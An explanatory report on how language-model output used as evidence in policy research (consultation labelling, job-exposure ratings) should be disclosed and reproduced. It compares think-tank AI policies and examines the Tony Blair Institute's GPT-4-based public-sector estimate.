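# Disclosure and reproducibility when language model output is cited as evidence in policy research

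## How a language model's output becomes evidence

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that generates replies to text input. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such programs. Policy researchers in government departments, think tanks and universities now use them for work that research assistants, survey panels and outside experts used to do. They publish the results as findings, such as the number of consultation replies in favour of a proposal or the share of jobs exposed to automation. Disclosure means telling readers which model produced a result and how. Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the same steps gets the same result. Both are harder with a language model than with a spreadsheet because the output is partly random, depends on the wording of the request, and often comes from a company that can change the program without notice.

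The main uses in policy research are these:

- In labelling (also called annotation), the researcher supplies documents and a set of categories, and the model assigns a category to each document.
- In rating, the model places each speech, occupation or technology on a numerical scale, often 0 to 100.
- In simulating respondents, the researcher describes a person to the model and treats the output as that person's answer to a survey.
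- In forecasting, the model produces a probability or a value for something the researcher does not yet know.
- In summarising literature, the model finds or condenses published studies, and the summary supports a statement about what is known.

Most uses so far have been labelling, at least in the leading journals. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched eight of these journals and found 27 papers that used a model to measure a social concept. Those papers included 50 tasks, of which 47 involved labelling and three involved simulated respondents.

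Using a model to help with wording is different from using it to produce evidence. *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research* (Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) leaves writing assistance aside and covers only models that code data or simulate people. The two uses are easy to tell apart in most cases. A report's findings would stand if someone undid a model's grammar edits, but a number calculated from a model's labels could not be reported without them.

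### From question to published claim

Suppose a city council proposes a 20 mph limit on residential streets and receives 100 written replies. An analyst wants to know how many support the proposal. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has been developing a tool for such questions. According to *Consult*, DSIT's public record of the tool, analysts can upload all the answers to a consultation and see how many agreed or disagreed with a policy change.

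The analyst first has to decide what "support" means. If one resident writes that the limit is fine provided the main road stays at 30, someone has to write a rule for whether that counts as support, opposition, or a third category. Desai and colleagues found that for 29 of their 50 tasks, the researchers gave the model only a word or short phrase for the concept, with no definition. Human coders who share a vague instruction can at least discuss what it means, whereas a model's output will reflect some blend of the ways its training text used the word, and nobody can inspect that blend. Once the rule is written, the analyst and a colleague label some of the replies by hand. They will treat these "gold labels" as correct when they check the model.

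The analyst next writes the prompt, the full text that goes into the model, which usually has two parts. The system prompt contains the standing instructions, such as the task, the definition of each category and perhaps some labelled examples. The user prompt contains the item to be labelled, here a single reply. The analyst's script sends 100 requests with identical instructions and a different reply in each.

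The script also has to name a model version, meaning one fixed release with an exact name or date. A brand name is not enough because it covers many releases. Some models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the parameters, store them and run the same model again years later. Others are closed, and researchers can use them only through the owner's service. The choice of model also affects the prompts. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that staff had to rewrite and re-test their prompts when they changed models while building the tool.

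Then the model runs. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain the calculation as a very large relative of logistic regression. From the input the model computes a long list of features, *h*. For every piece of text that could come next (a "token", usually a word or part of one) it holds a learned list of weights, *w*. The probability of candidate *i* is

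P(next piece = *i* | input) = exp(*wᵢ* · *h*) / Σⱼ exp(*wⱼ* · *h*)

The program picks one piece at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is by dividing the scores before the exponential. Suppose the conditional reply about the main road yields probabilities of 0.6 for "support", 0.3 for "oppose" and 0.1 for "unclear". At temperature 1, about 60 per cent of runs will return "support", and at 0.5 about 78 per cent will. At zero, the program always takes the most likely piece, but Fang and colleagues warn that small differences in output can remain because of such things as server scheduling. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) point out in *Large Language Models* that many reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer, do not let users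 set the temperature at all. At any temperature, the most likely continuation may not be the correct label.

The model replies in prose, so the analyst needs a rule for turning the reply into a label. In Fang and colleagues' worked example, a request to score a student's study goal from 0 to 2 produced five numbered observations and a concluding paragraph before the score. Such rules can make mistakes. A script that looks for the word "support", for example, will count "does not support" as a yes. Forcing the model to return only a label in a fixed format prevents most of these problems. Refusals are harder to handle. Among the papers that Desai and colleagues examined, one team discarded texts that set off a content filter, and another resubmitted its request until it got a number. If three furious replies to the council trigger a refusal and are dropped, the total falls to 97, and the missing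 replies are probably all from opponents. Only four of the 27 papers explained how raw replies were turned into labels.

Finally, the analyst counts sixty replies labelled "support", and the council's report says that 60 per cent of respondents back the limit. A press release then says that 60 per cent of residents do, which is wrong even if every label is correct, because respondents chose to take part. Internal guidance at the Department for Transport discourages exact percentages even for respondents, preferring phrases like "a dominant view was".

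### Measurement, opinion or checked draft

Readers can interpret a model's output in more than one way, and each interpretation needs its own kind of check. The council's 60 per cent, for example, looks like a count but may not be one.

One way to use a language model's output as evidence is to treat the model as an instrument. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) compares the model to a thermometer, which people check for calibration rather than honesty. Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer make the most confident case for this view in *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (2026). They compared OpenAI's GPT models with human labels on more than 1,000 tasks and found the models generally indistinguishable from human raters. OpenAI supported the work and employs the lead author. The paper requires a measurement to be accurate, meaning that it agrees with an accepted benchmark, and direct, meaning that it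 rests on the content the researcher means to measure. A model that labels a reply "support" because the writer mentions a cycling club may be accurate on most replies but fail the second requirement.

Checking a measurement means comparing it with gold labels for the same task. Ludwig and colleagues argue that good scores on general tests of ability are no substitute, because performance on one task is a poor predictor of performance on another that looks similar. The comparison also has to account for chance agreement. If 90 of the 100 replies supported the limit, a program that printed "support" every time would match 90 per cent of the gold labels while measuring nothing. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa subtract the agreement expected by chance, so that program would score zero. The Department for Transport had its tool mark which themes appeared in each consultation reply, then compared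 the tool's marks with those of people who had not seen them. Raw agreement was 93 per cent but kappa was 0.71, because most themes are absent from most replies and it is easy to agree that a theme is absent.

Comparing a model's output with gold labels can show that the model is applying the wrong criteria, as well as how often it is wrong. Fang and colleagues first got an agreement score of 0.222 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) for ten student conversations. When they examined the disagreements, they found that the model's stated reasons included whether a goal was measurable and actionable, although the rubric covered only whether it was specific. Revised instructions raised the agreement score to 0.894. Without gold labels, the model's first set of scores would have looked usable. Desai and colleagues found eight tasks for which authors reported no checks.

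Simulated respondents are also a form of measurement, but they are meant to measure a population, and the link between the output and what it measures is weaker. A model told to answer as a Midwestern farmer imitates what such a person might say. As *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) puts it, the model is not drawing a farmer from any population. The way to check simulated answers is therefore to compare them with a sample of real people's answers to the same questions. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that simulated answers can stretch a small human sample but cannot fully replace it.

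Now suppose the analyst puts the replies aside and asks the model how many injuries the new limit would prevent. The model has nothing to label, and a reader will take its answer as something like an expert's opinion. A reader would ask whether a human expert was reliable, sincere and well placed to know, but much of this doesn't apply to a model. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model inherits traces of other people's testimony, but no speaker takes responsibility for what it produces. That leaves the model's track record, which the analyst can test by asking many questions whose answers later become known, excluding any whose answers were already in the training data, and checking whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

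*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tries to build such a record. The Delphi method collects expert estimates in structured rounds, with revision in between, and the paper uses language models in place of the experts. The estimates were accurate and calibrated across three benchmarks and three reproduced expert studies. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were more wary. They wanted simulated experts to go through the same structured process as human ones, and they regarded calibration against known outcomes as unresolved, especially because human expert groups disagree with each other on the risks in question. A good record on questions with known answers supports using a model on similar questions, but it is much weaker evidence that the model's estimates of rare catastrophes are reliable, because there are few outcomes to score them against.

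Finally, the output may be a draft. The analyst asks for a page on the main objections to the speed limit, goes through the replies, corrects the page and signs it. The evidence is then the analyst's own judgement, and the analyst answers for it. Whether this is true depends on how the analyst checks the draft. For a literature summary, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, would check whether the sources exist, whether they cover the relevant scholarship, and whether each summary matches its study. Coverage is the hardest of these to check because the page doesn't show what was left out. The Department for Transport's tool, working alone, found 124 of the 165 themes that human analysts had identified. A reviewer who only edited the tool's list would miss the other 41. The department therefore has reviewers read a random sample of the replies, which takes between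 one and five hours per hundred.

Even diligent reviewers tend to move towards an answer they have already been shown. When people labelled replies independently, the department's tool scored 0.75 against their labels on F1, which combines the share of true labels found with the share of assigned labels that are right. When people started from the tool's labels and changed those they disagreed with, it scored 0.93. The scores come from different datasets, so the difference between them is not a clean estimate of the tool's influence on reviewers, but the department acknowledges the risk. The 0.75 is the better guide to how well the tool performs unaided.

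### Getting the same result again

Reproducibility is easy to confuse with robustness. A result is reproducible if the same data, code, model and prompt produce it again. A researcher could test this by running the council's 100 replies through the same script tomorrow. A result is robust if other reasonable models, versions or prompts produce a similar result from the same data. Sending the replies to a different company's model would test this.

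Authors define these terms differently. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, call the former property "replicability" and use "reproducibility" for applying the same model to new data, though they note that some disciplines reverse the two terms. "Reproducible" may therefore mean any of these things in a given paper, so it helps to check what the authors held constant. Findings on robustness also differ. Asirvatham and colleagues found that prompt wording made little difference to labels, whereas Ludwig and colleagues found that changing the model and prompt altered the size, sign and significance of statistical estimates.

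Quantitative research has traditionally counted a result as reproducible if the same code and data return the same digits. A partly random instrument will fail that test even when nothing is wrong. Suppose that 55 of the council's replies are always labelled "support", 35 never are, and ten are borderline, each labelled "support" in half of all runs. Two runs will then agree on every label about once in 1,024 attempts, and their totals will match less than one time in five. Yet the count averages 60, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, and some 98 per cent of runs land between 57 and 63. A repeat that gave 58 would therefore not undermine the finding.

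Human coders do not meet the standard of exact reproducibility either. Two trained coders using the same codebook produce different labels, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suspect that even a single coder would label the same material differently a year later. The Department for Transport cites a 2023 experiment by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli in which pairs of trained annotators gave the same label about 79 per cent of the time, while repeated runs of an early ChatGPT model at low temperature did so about 97 per cent of the time.

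Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose comparing distributions instead. The original author runs the task several times with a fixed version and prompt, and reports the average and the spread. A repeat succeeds if its results fall within margins set in advance, for instance two standard deviations either side of the reported mean. Margins also apply to the spread, the number of individual labels that change between runs, and any statistical estimates built on the labels. These extra conditions matter because the total can stay steady while individual labels and subgroup results change. If all ten borderline replies came from the 20 businesses that wrote in, overall support would vary by 1.6 percentage points from run to run and support among businesses by about eight.

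Passing the test shows that a result is stable, not that it is correct. When Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used Gemma 4, an open-weight model, to classify political advertising, separate runs produced F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. The scores were highly consistent, but few researchers would want to build on that level of accuracy. Likewise, a model that counted every conditional yes as support would give the council the same inflated figure each time, and the error would be found only by comparing the model's output with the gold labels.

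The test also requires the original author to run the prompt several times and report the spread. If an analyst runs it once and publishes "60 per cent", and a later run returns 56, nobody can tell whether the new result contradicts the finding or is ordinary variation.

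## How think tanks use language models and what their own rules require

To judge a figure like the council's 60 per cent, a reader needs to know which model version produced the labels, what the prompt was, and how much the count varied between runs. In policy research, the publisher usually decides whether the author has to report any of this. The publisher is often a think tank, an institute that studies public policy and tries to influence it. Think tanks publish most of their work themselves, under their own rules.

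### How many people use the tools, and for what

The most direct evidence comes from the UK, where academics invited 554 analysts and researchers at 94 think tanks to take a survey and interviewed eight of them in depth. They reported in May 2026 that generative AI (tools that create text, images or code, including language models) plays only a small part in policy analysis. Analysts used it for menial tasks and to publicise finished work, but people still developed the ideas and proposals. Analysts worried most that careless use would lower the quality of analysis, and some were uneasy that their employers had no firm rules. Those who ignored the survey invitation may use the tools more or less than those who accepted, and analysts may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they relied on AI for part of their thinking.

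An older survey found much wider use, but mostly among communications staff. WonkComms, a network for people who publicise think tank research, collected 111 responses from 21 countries between February and April 2024. On Think Tanks' *AI use in think tanks* (2024) reports that 90 per cent of respondents used AI at work, chiefly for writing, editing and transcribing, though only 22 per cent did so regularly or extensively. Just 26 per cent said that research teams in their organisation used it, and they may not have seen those teams' work. A quarter of respondents had used AI without disclosing it, but this did not necessarily break a rule, because many think tanks had none at the time and few would expect a disclosure on a social media post.

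The most detailed figures come from the *2026 AI Survey* (2026) by the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), a US professional body. The survey drew 322 responses in April and May. In the past year, 84 per cent of respondents had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude for research or policy analysis, and about two-thirds used AI tools at least weekly.

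In APPAM's *AI Survey Questions and Results*, 67 per cent of respondents had tried AI for reviewing literature, 57 per cent for analysing data and 46 per cent for qualitative or text analysis, which would include labelling consultation replies. These figures include people who didn't find the tools useful. Only 8 per cent had access to a model through an API, which lets a script send requests to the model, and 9 per cent built, adapted or ran their own models. Even if those two groups don't overlap and everyone in them analysed text, at least about 29 per cent of respondents must have analysed text with a chat assistant or another ready-made tool. Chat assistants often select the model version automatically, don't show their standing instructions and have no temperature setting, so an analyst who uses one may be unable to report those details even if an editor asks for them.

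APPAM recruited respondents through social media, a newsletter and an email from its president, so people interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. More than half of the respondents worked at large research universities. Only 13 per cent (about 42 people) described themselves as nonprofit or think tank researchers, and 8 per cent (about 26) as government analysts or researchers. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) describes a larger survey of academics by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Of the 1,260 social scientists surveyed, more than 80 per cent had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20 per cent had adopted coding agents.

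There is even less evidence on government analysts. For *The future of Generative AI in policy work*, Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 senior public servants from 22 Australian government bodies. The interviewees described colleagues using generative AI tools to summarise documents, search an agency's own guidance and add code to econometric models, sometimes with tools their agency had not authorised. The researchers chose people who knew about AI in policy work and found others through referrals, so the interviews can show what kinds of use exist but not how common they are. Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* (2025) reports that more than half of 287 UK public servants used generative AI day to day and that 42 per cent had encountered errors caused by it. Those respondents worked in finance, transformation and digital roles, so the figures are weak evidence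 about policy analysts.

All of these surveys count users, so a think tank where everyone uses a chatbot to tidy sentences would score higher than one where a single economist uses a model to produce the headline number. Evidence of the second kind of use comes mostly from individual cases. The Tony Blair Institute, for instance, has published an estimate, based on a model's ratings of job tasks, of how much public-sector work AI could do. In On Think Tanks' *Walking the talk* (2026), Tony Bader, a consultant who advises research institutes on AI, describes a mid-sized policy research organisation whose staff routinely pasted raw interview transcripts into public tools to code them and pick out themes. Managers learned of this only through an internal review. The chief information officer of the Urban Institute in Washington has said that the time needed for literature reviews could fall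 from 80 hours to between four and eight, according to Exchange Design's *Insights on Responsible AI Adoption from the Urban Institute*. A saving that large would be hard to achieve if someone still read every study in full.

### What authors have to tell readers

Brookings set up a group of 17 staff to draft its AI rules, and the group found little public guidance from other think tanks, according to Brookings' *Putting research into practice*. At least 15 others have published a policy or statement of their own. In the APPAM survey, however, 38 per cent of respondents said their institution had no formal rules on AI in research, and another 15 per cent didn't know. About 91 per cent wanted clearer standards for disclosure.

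The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy in Minneapolis has the strictest rule. IATP (2025) bars staff from using AI-generated material "as a research source or basis for analysis", which would rule out the council's count. Staff may have a model summarise a document for internal use, though the institute discourages this and requires them to read the original before they cite it.

Several other statements are too general to determine what an author should report. Chatham House's *Our editorial standards* makes humans accountable for all analysis. The Institute for Fiscal Studies in London has a one-paragraph statement, *Use of AI tools in our work*, which promises that staff review anything AI has contributed to. Equitable Growth's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Disclosure* makes similar commitments but, despite its title, does not require authors to disclose AI use in a particular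 publication. The Roosevelt Institute's *Statement on Roosevelt's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires public use to be "transparent" without specifying what that involves. The Population Reference Bureau promises to disclose "substantive" uses, but the only example in its *Policies & Governance* is a visual product.

The more specific policies differ a great deal. If the analyst who counted the council's replies worked at Brookings, its *Provisional Principles for the Use of Generative AI* (2024) would require the analyst to tell a supervisor, reviewer or editor, but not the public. Brookings requires public disclosure for AI-generated images and for AI text reproduced "verbatim at length", and the analyst's percentage is neither. Stimson Center's *AI Policy for Stimson Publications* (2025) has much the same rule, except that editors may also ask for a public note when a research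 publication makes substantial use of AI. The Institute for Government in London includes a general pointer to its AI statement in every publication. It acknowledges that AI tools support parts of its analysis, but its authors give specifics only when a model has drafted body text, which is rare, or when a photograph is AI-generated.

At other think tanks, the analyst would have to publish a disclosure. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, requires a disclaimer whenever AI has assisted any part of the research or writing. Following its template (RUSI, 2026), the analyst would say that a language model helped "analyse data on" the consultation replies, without naming the model. Under the Arab Reform Initiative's *Guidelines for Use and Disclosure of Artificial Intelligence*, the disclosure would also name the tool. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF)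 in New Delhi asks for the model's name and version number. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) asks for the system's name along with its version, the date of use, or both.

Only two of the policies ever require authors to publish their method, and not just the tasks the model helped with. The *Policy for Use of Generative AI* (2024) from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bangalore, requires an outline of the method when AI supports the analysis. Guidelines from the Public Policy Institute of California (2026) don't require staff to disclose AI use publicly if the content goes through normal human review. If staff cannot verify the material item by item, for instance because a model has gathered a large amount of information from the web, they must disclose the use of AI and the method they used to limit errors.

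The table compares these nine policies. None of them calls for authors to report how many times they ran a prompt or requires them to keep the model's raw output, so the table has no columns for either.

| Think tank and date of policy | What authors must disclose publicly | Where | Tool name | Version | Date of use | Prompt | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, January 2024 | AI images; long verbatim text | Image credit or citation | For verbatim text | No | No | No | Required |
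| Takshashila Institution, June 2024 | All use except as a search engine; method if AI supports analysis | In the publication | In sample wording only | No | No | Record recommended, not published | Required |
| FAS, March 2025 | All use | Sentence at the end | Yes | Version or date | Version or date | No | Required |
| Stimson Center, December 2025 | AI images and video; long verbatim text; substantial use if editors ask | Acknowledgements, methodology or similar | Not specified | No | No | No | Required, and reported to editors |
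| RUSI, February 2026 | Any help with research or writing | Annex or methodology section | No, but line manager is told | No | No | Delete after use | Required |
| Institute for Government, March 2026 | AI-drafted body text and AI photographs, both exceptional | In the output, plus a general statement | No | No | No | No | Staff accountable for accuracy |
| PPIC, July 2026 | Output that staff cannot verify item by item, with method for limiting error | Final publication | No | No | No | No | Required, or a method for limiting error |
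| ORF, undated (file stamped May 2026) | All use | Acknowledgement | Yes | Yes | No | No | Required |
| Arab Reform Initiative, undated | All use | Acknowledgements | Yes | No | No | No | Required |

RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), two of the largest American think tanks, appear to have no public policy on how their own staff use AI. The Urban Institute has one, which it updated in March 2025. Exchange Design describes that policy as cautious about external publications and permissive about outside tools, as long as staff keep confidential information out of them.

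### Accountability is not repeatability

Most of these rules cover whether the author wrote the text, whether the facts are right, and who is responsible if they are wrong. These are sensible concerns, particularly after several institutions published references that models had invented. But an author can address all three and still leave an outsider unable to repeat the analysis. To repeat the council's count, someone would need the replies, the exact model version, the full prompt, any settings, the rule for turning the model's answers into labels, and the number of runs. Each of the nine policies requires fewer than half of these items.

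Some of the triggers for public disclosure are also poorly suited to evidence. Brookings and Stimson Center focus on images and long passages of text, where a reader might mistake a machine's work for a person's. But an author can have a model label ten thousand documents and report a percentage without publishing any of the model's words. Stimson editors may look for undisclosed use with screening tools, stylistic review and citation checks, and an author about whom they have repeated concerns can no longer publish there. These checks may catch a machine-written paragraph or a false reference, but they would not catch model-generated labels in a spreadsheet.

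There is a reasonable case for the lighter rules when a language model is used for editing or finding sources. PRB likens its use of AI to that of a search engine, a spreadsheet or a programming language, and reports aren't expected to name the spreadsheet software they used. If a named expert has checked a result and stands behind it, a note about software could seem unnecessary. The comparison is weaker for labelling, because a language model may give different labels when the task is repeated, while a spreadsheet returns the same total every time. An economist's statistical code is a closer comparison, and economists are often expected to share it.

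PPIC's policy comes closest to a rule designed for evidence, because it requires more disclosure when people are less able to check the model's output. An analyst who used a model to label a hundred council replies could read them all, so she probably wouldn't have to disclose it, but she would have to if there were a hundred thousand. The policy's weakness is that it exempts material that people have reviewed. Reviewers who start from a model's labels may be inclined to agree with them, and readers would never learn that a model was involved.

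Rules that require authors to disclose every use of a model have a different weakness. Under the RUSI policy, a paper carries a disclaimer whether its author used a model only to correct punctuation or its central chart depends on a model's output. The template helps by separating proofreading from data analysis. It ends with a warning that the content may contain errors and a statement that the institute accepts no liability for its use, but readers can't learn from either how accurate the model was on the task.

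Even when a policy asks for the model version, the disclosure may not be specific enough to be useful. ORF's sample acknowledgement credits "ChatGPT 5.2" with a literature survey and a draft outline, then credits "Google Gemini" with a diagram and gives no version. "ChatGPT 5.2" identifies a generation of models, but not a dated release or the settings. The sample from FAS reads "ideas refined using Claude (Feb 2025)", which would let a reader work out roughly which models were available that month. That is probably enough for work that a person then rewrites, but for a dataset of labels it leaves several models that could have produced them. Descriptions of methods can be vague too. The Takshashila Institution requires an outline of the method, but one of its sample disclosures says only that ChatGPT supported the analysis.

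Takshashila is the only one of the nine to recommend that authors keep their prompts. The record need not be public, but a colleague could use it later to audit a claim. RUSI, by contrast, requires staff who use outside AI services to opt out of data collection and "delete prompts permanently after use", so that the provider cannot train on them or pass them on. The privacy reason is sound, but an analyst who deletes everything cannot show a critic what the model was told to do. An analyst could perhaps keep a copy outside the service, though the policy does not ask for one.

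Privacy and record-keeping conflict less than they appear to, because the standing instructions for a labelling task usually contain nothing confidential. The sensitive material is in the items to be labelled. None of the policies distinguishes between the two, but a think tank could publish the instructions and either restrict access to the items or destroy them. An outsider could then not repeat the count, but could see what the analyst meant by "support" and try the same instructions on other documents.

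### Why think tanks differ from journals

Journals ask for more than think tanks do, at least in their written policies, and are better placed to enforce it. A journal is separate from its authors, so an editor can refuse to publish until they supply the data. A think tank employs most of its authors, chooses the reviewers and publishes the result. Some think tank review is thorough. Chatham House, for example, sends its reports and research papers to internal and external reviewers. Its policy papers, which give quick advice on fast-moving topics, go only to internal reviewers.

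In-house review makes internal disclosure more useful. An editor at Brookings who learns that a model labelled the data can ask to see the prompt and the error rate before publication. But the editor has to know what to ask for, and readers cannot tell whether anyone asked.

A think tank that wants to influence a bill may also have only a few weeks, while a journal can take a year. This is a fair reason to label fewer documents by hand, since hand labelling takes days of skilled work. It is a weaker reason for not saving the prompt, the version name and the raw output, because a script can save them as it runs. Running the council's hundred replies ten times instead of once would also add little delay.

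Think tanks also rely heavily on people who speak on condition of anonymity. ORF forbids staff to upload transcripts of confidential interviews to an AI tool. The organisation in Bader's account changed its rules after it found out what staff were doing. It now allows AI summaries only after staff have removed identifying details and put the transcripts through a secure system that keeps no copies, and a person must review the summaries before they enter a report. These steps protect interviewees, but they also prevent outsiders from checking the summaries against what was said.

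Many journals in economics and political science expect authors to deposit data and code in an archive, but think tanks generally have no equivalent rule. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) come closest. They require teams to document data, methods and assumptions "to the greatest extent feasible", partly for readers who want to replicate the work. Code and data sets are optional supplements. The standards do not mention AI, but a RAND researcher who followed them faithfully would report more about a model-labelled dataset than the Brookings AI principles require. Brookings authors must also follow the institution's general research rules, so a think tank's AI policy alone may understate what it expects.

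### Guidance for government researchers

Official guidance tends to leave decisions about disclosure to individual agencies. The US Office of Personnel Management, as quoted by Air University, advises federal employees to follow their agency's policy on "when and how to disclose uses of GenAI". The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal earth science agency, has its own guidance. It tells scientists to evaluate, monitor and disclose the risks that generative AI poses to their work, and supplies example statements for scientific publications. These statements are separate from the annual inventory of AI uses that the agency's parent department requires. The distinction is useful because an inventory entry can show that an agency has a tool without showing which findings depend on it.

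The parent department's policy also covers where data may go. The US Department of the Interior (2026) describes a "trust boundary", a security perimeter around approved systems, and warns that public tools do not offer the same assurance as those the department licenses. For a researcher with sensitive records, a boundary like this may determine which model to use before accuracy is considered.

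The European Commission updated its guidelines on generative AI in research in May 2026. They are recommendations based on principles such as accountability and transparency (civil.today, *Updated guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*, 2026). The UK government issued an AI Playbook for public bodies in February 2025, but in a Global Government Forum survey that summer, only 32 per cent of public servants agreed that their organisation gave enough guidance on safe use.

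British departments have done better at documenting particular tools. The Department for Transport's published evaluation of its consultation tool gives agreement scores, missed themes and the time human review takes. None of the nine think tanks requires nearly as much of an author. An analyst who applies the tool to a new consultation still has to check how well it works there and report which version and prompts produced the published figures.

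## How the choice of model changes a result: ratings of jobs exposed to AI

In July 2024 the former British prime minister Tony Blair presented an estimate that AI could save a fifth of UK public-sector workers' time. The estimate, published in the Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), depended on GPT-4's ratings of thousands of work tasks. Researchers have since put similar questions to several models and compared the results.

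### A fifth of public-sector time

The institute's researchers started with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in nearly 1,000 occupations. They needed a judgement on all 19,281 tasks and decided that asking experts would take too much work. GPT-4 did poorly on some of the sample tasks when they asked it directly, so they split the question into stages. According to the paper's method section, quoted in PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Institute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024), GPT-4 first categorised each task on several features that the researchers thought would determine whether AI could do it. They then fed those answers into a second prompt. In the last stage, GPT-4 named a type of AI tool for the task, estimated the time it would save and judged whether it would be worth the cost.

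The institute combined these estimates with UK employment data and concluded that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. It assumed that 2.3 million people in short-staffed professions, such as nurses and doctors, would use the saved time to cut unpaid overtime, and so would keep their jobs. This assumption reduced the saving to a sixth. A sixth of the £240 billion wage bill is £40 billion, close to the £41 billion a year that the institute published. Running costs of about £4 billion left a net saving of £37 billion. Each percentage point of working time is worth about £2.4 billion across the whole wage bill, so slightly more cautious answers from the model would have lowered the published saving by billions of pounds.

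The full paper explained GPT-4's role early on and warned that language models "may or may not give reliable results". The executive summary on the institute's website credits the figures to "our analysis" and doesn't mention GPT-4. Several news outlets also repeated the findings without mentioning GPT-4. 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research* drew attention to the method and quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who compared the method to shaking a Magic 8 ball. Bender also argued that prompting GPT-4 in two different ways could not make its answers reliable.

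The institute replied that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". Its staff had refined a set of rules on about 200 tasks, checking GPT-4's output against expert assessments and published studies, before applying the rules to the whole database. The institute described this as training a version of ChatGPT, but putting rules in a prompt doesn't change the model. The check was sensible, but the institute gave no agreement score in its reply. Even a good score would overstate accuracy on the other 19,000 tasks, because the staff had adjusted the rules to suit those 200.

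The blog post *Credible Estimates and Open Science* credits the institute for admitting that it used GPT-4, but objects that the paper lacks the detail needed to replicate the findings. It also doubts that experts would have done much better. For example, one O*NET task is to compile and analyse data on drainage and the location of structures for environmental reports. People probably use some form of AI for this already, and better tools would change the task as well as speed it up, so it isn't clear how any rater, human or model, should answer.

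That October, the Tony Blair Institute defended the approach in the technical annex to a follow-up report, *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024), which estimated that AI could save almost a quarter of private-sector working time. The annex describes ChatGPT's ratings as a form of "the wisdom of the crowds", because the model learned from text by so many people. It also reports that the estimated time savings for management analysts (24.7 per cent) and project-management specialists (19.5 per cent) were very close to those in an empirical study of similar work. That is useful evidence about those two occupations. The crowd argument is weaker, because a crowd's average is accurate only if its members' errors tend to cancel out, and people who write about AI may err in the same direction. Neither argument shows whether another model's ratings would also have led to an estimate of a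 fifth.

### The scores that other studies borrow

The institute's approach resembles an earlier one from OpenAI. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced what economists call exposure scores, which rate how much of a job's work an AI system could do or speed up. Their rubric puts each O*NET task into one of three categories:

- E0 means that a language model could not halve the time the task takes without lowering quality.
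- E1 means that a language model could do so on its own.
- E2 means that it could do so only with additional software built on top of it.

The most widely used score, called beta, counts an E1 task as 1 and an E2 task as 0.5, then averages across the job. If a job has ten equally important tasks, three E1, four E2 and three E0, its beta is (3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = 0.5. Counting only the E1 tasks would give 0.3, and counting E2 tasks in full would give 0.7. The paper estimated that about 80 per cent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and that about 19 per cent could have at least half affected. Two sets of scores were released, one from human raters and one from GPT-4.

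Much of the later research relies on the GPT-4 ratings. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) lists *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) among the studies that use them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, based on US payroll records. In November 2026, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* still used the GPT-4 ratings as its main measure of exposure to language models.

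In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) trace the scores through papers by universities, research organisations, AI companies and governments. The researchers who created the scores had warned that they might not be valid if occupations cannot be broken down into tasks. Lund and colleagues found that policy papers often omit such warnings when they reuse the scores. The scores also describe what a 2023 model could do in American jobs. Researchers in Denmark and the UK had to match American job categories to their own, and the Danish team could study only the occupations that matched cleanly.

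Ratings reused from earlier research are easy to miss under think tanks' disclosure rules. An economist who downloads the GPT-4 ratings and merges them with payroll data may never use a language model directly, and so may have nothing to disclose under a policy about the use of AI tools, even though the model's ratings determine which workers count as exposed.

### The same rubric with newer models

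Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, tested how much exposure ratings depend on the model. They gave Eloundou and colleagues' rubric and the same O*NET tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Pairs of models agreed on between 57 and 73 per cent of labels. Two raters choosing at random among the three labels would agree a third of the time. The original GPT-4 ratings matched human ones 66 per cent of the time, so these newer models disagree with one another about as much as GPT-4 disagreed with people.

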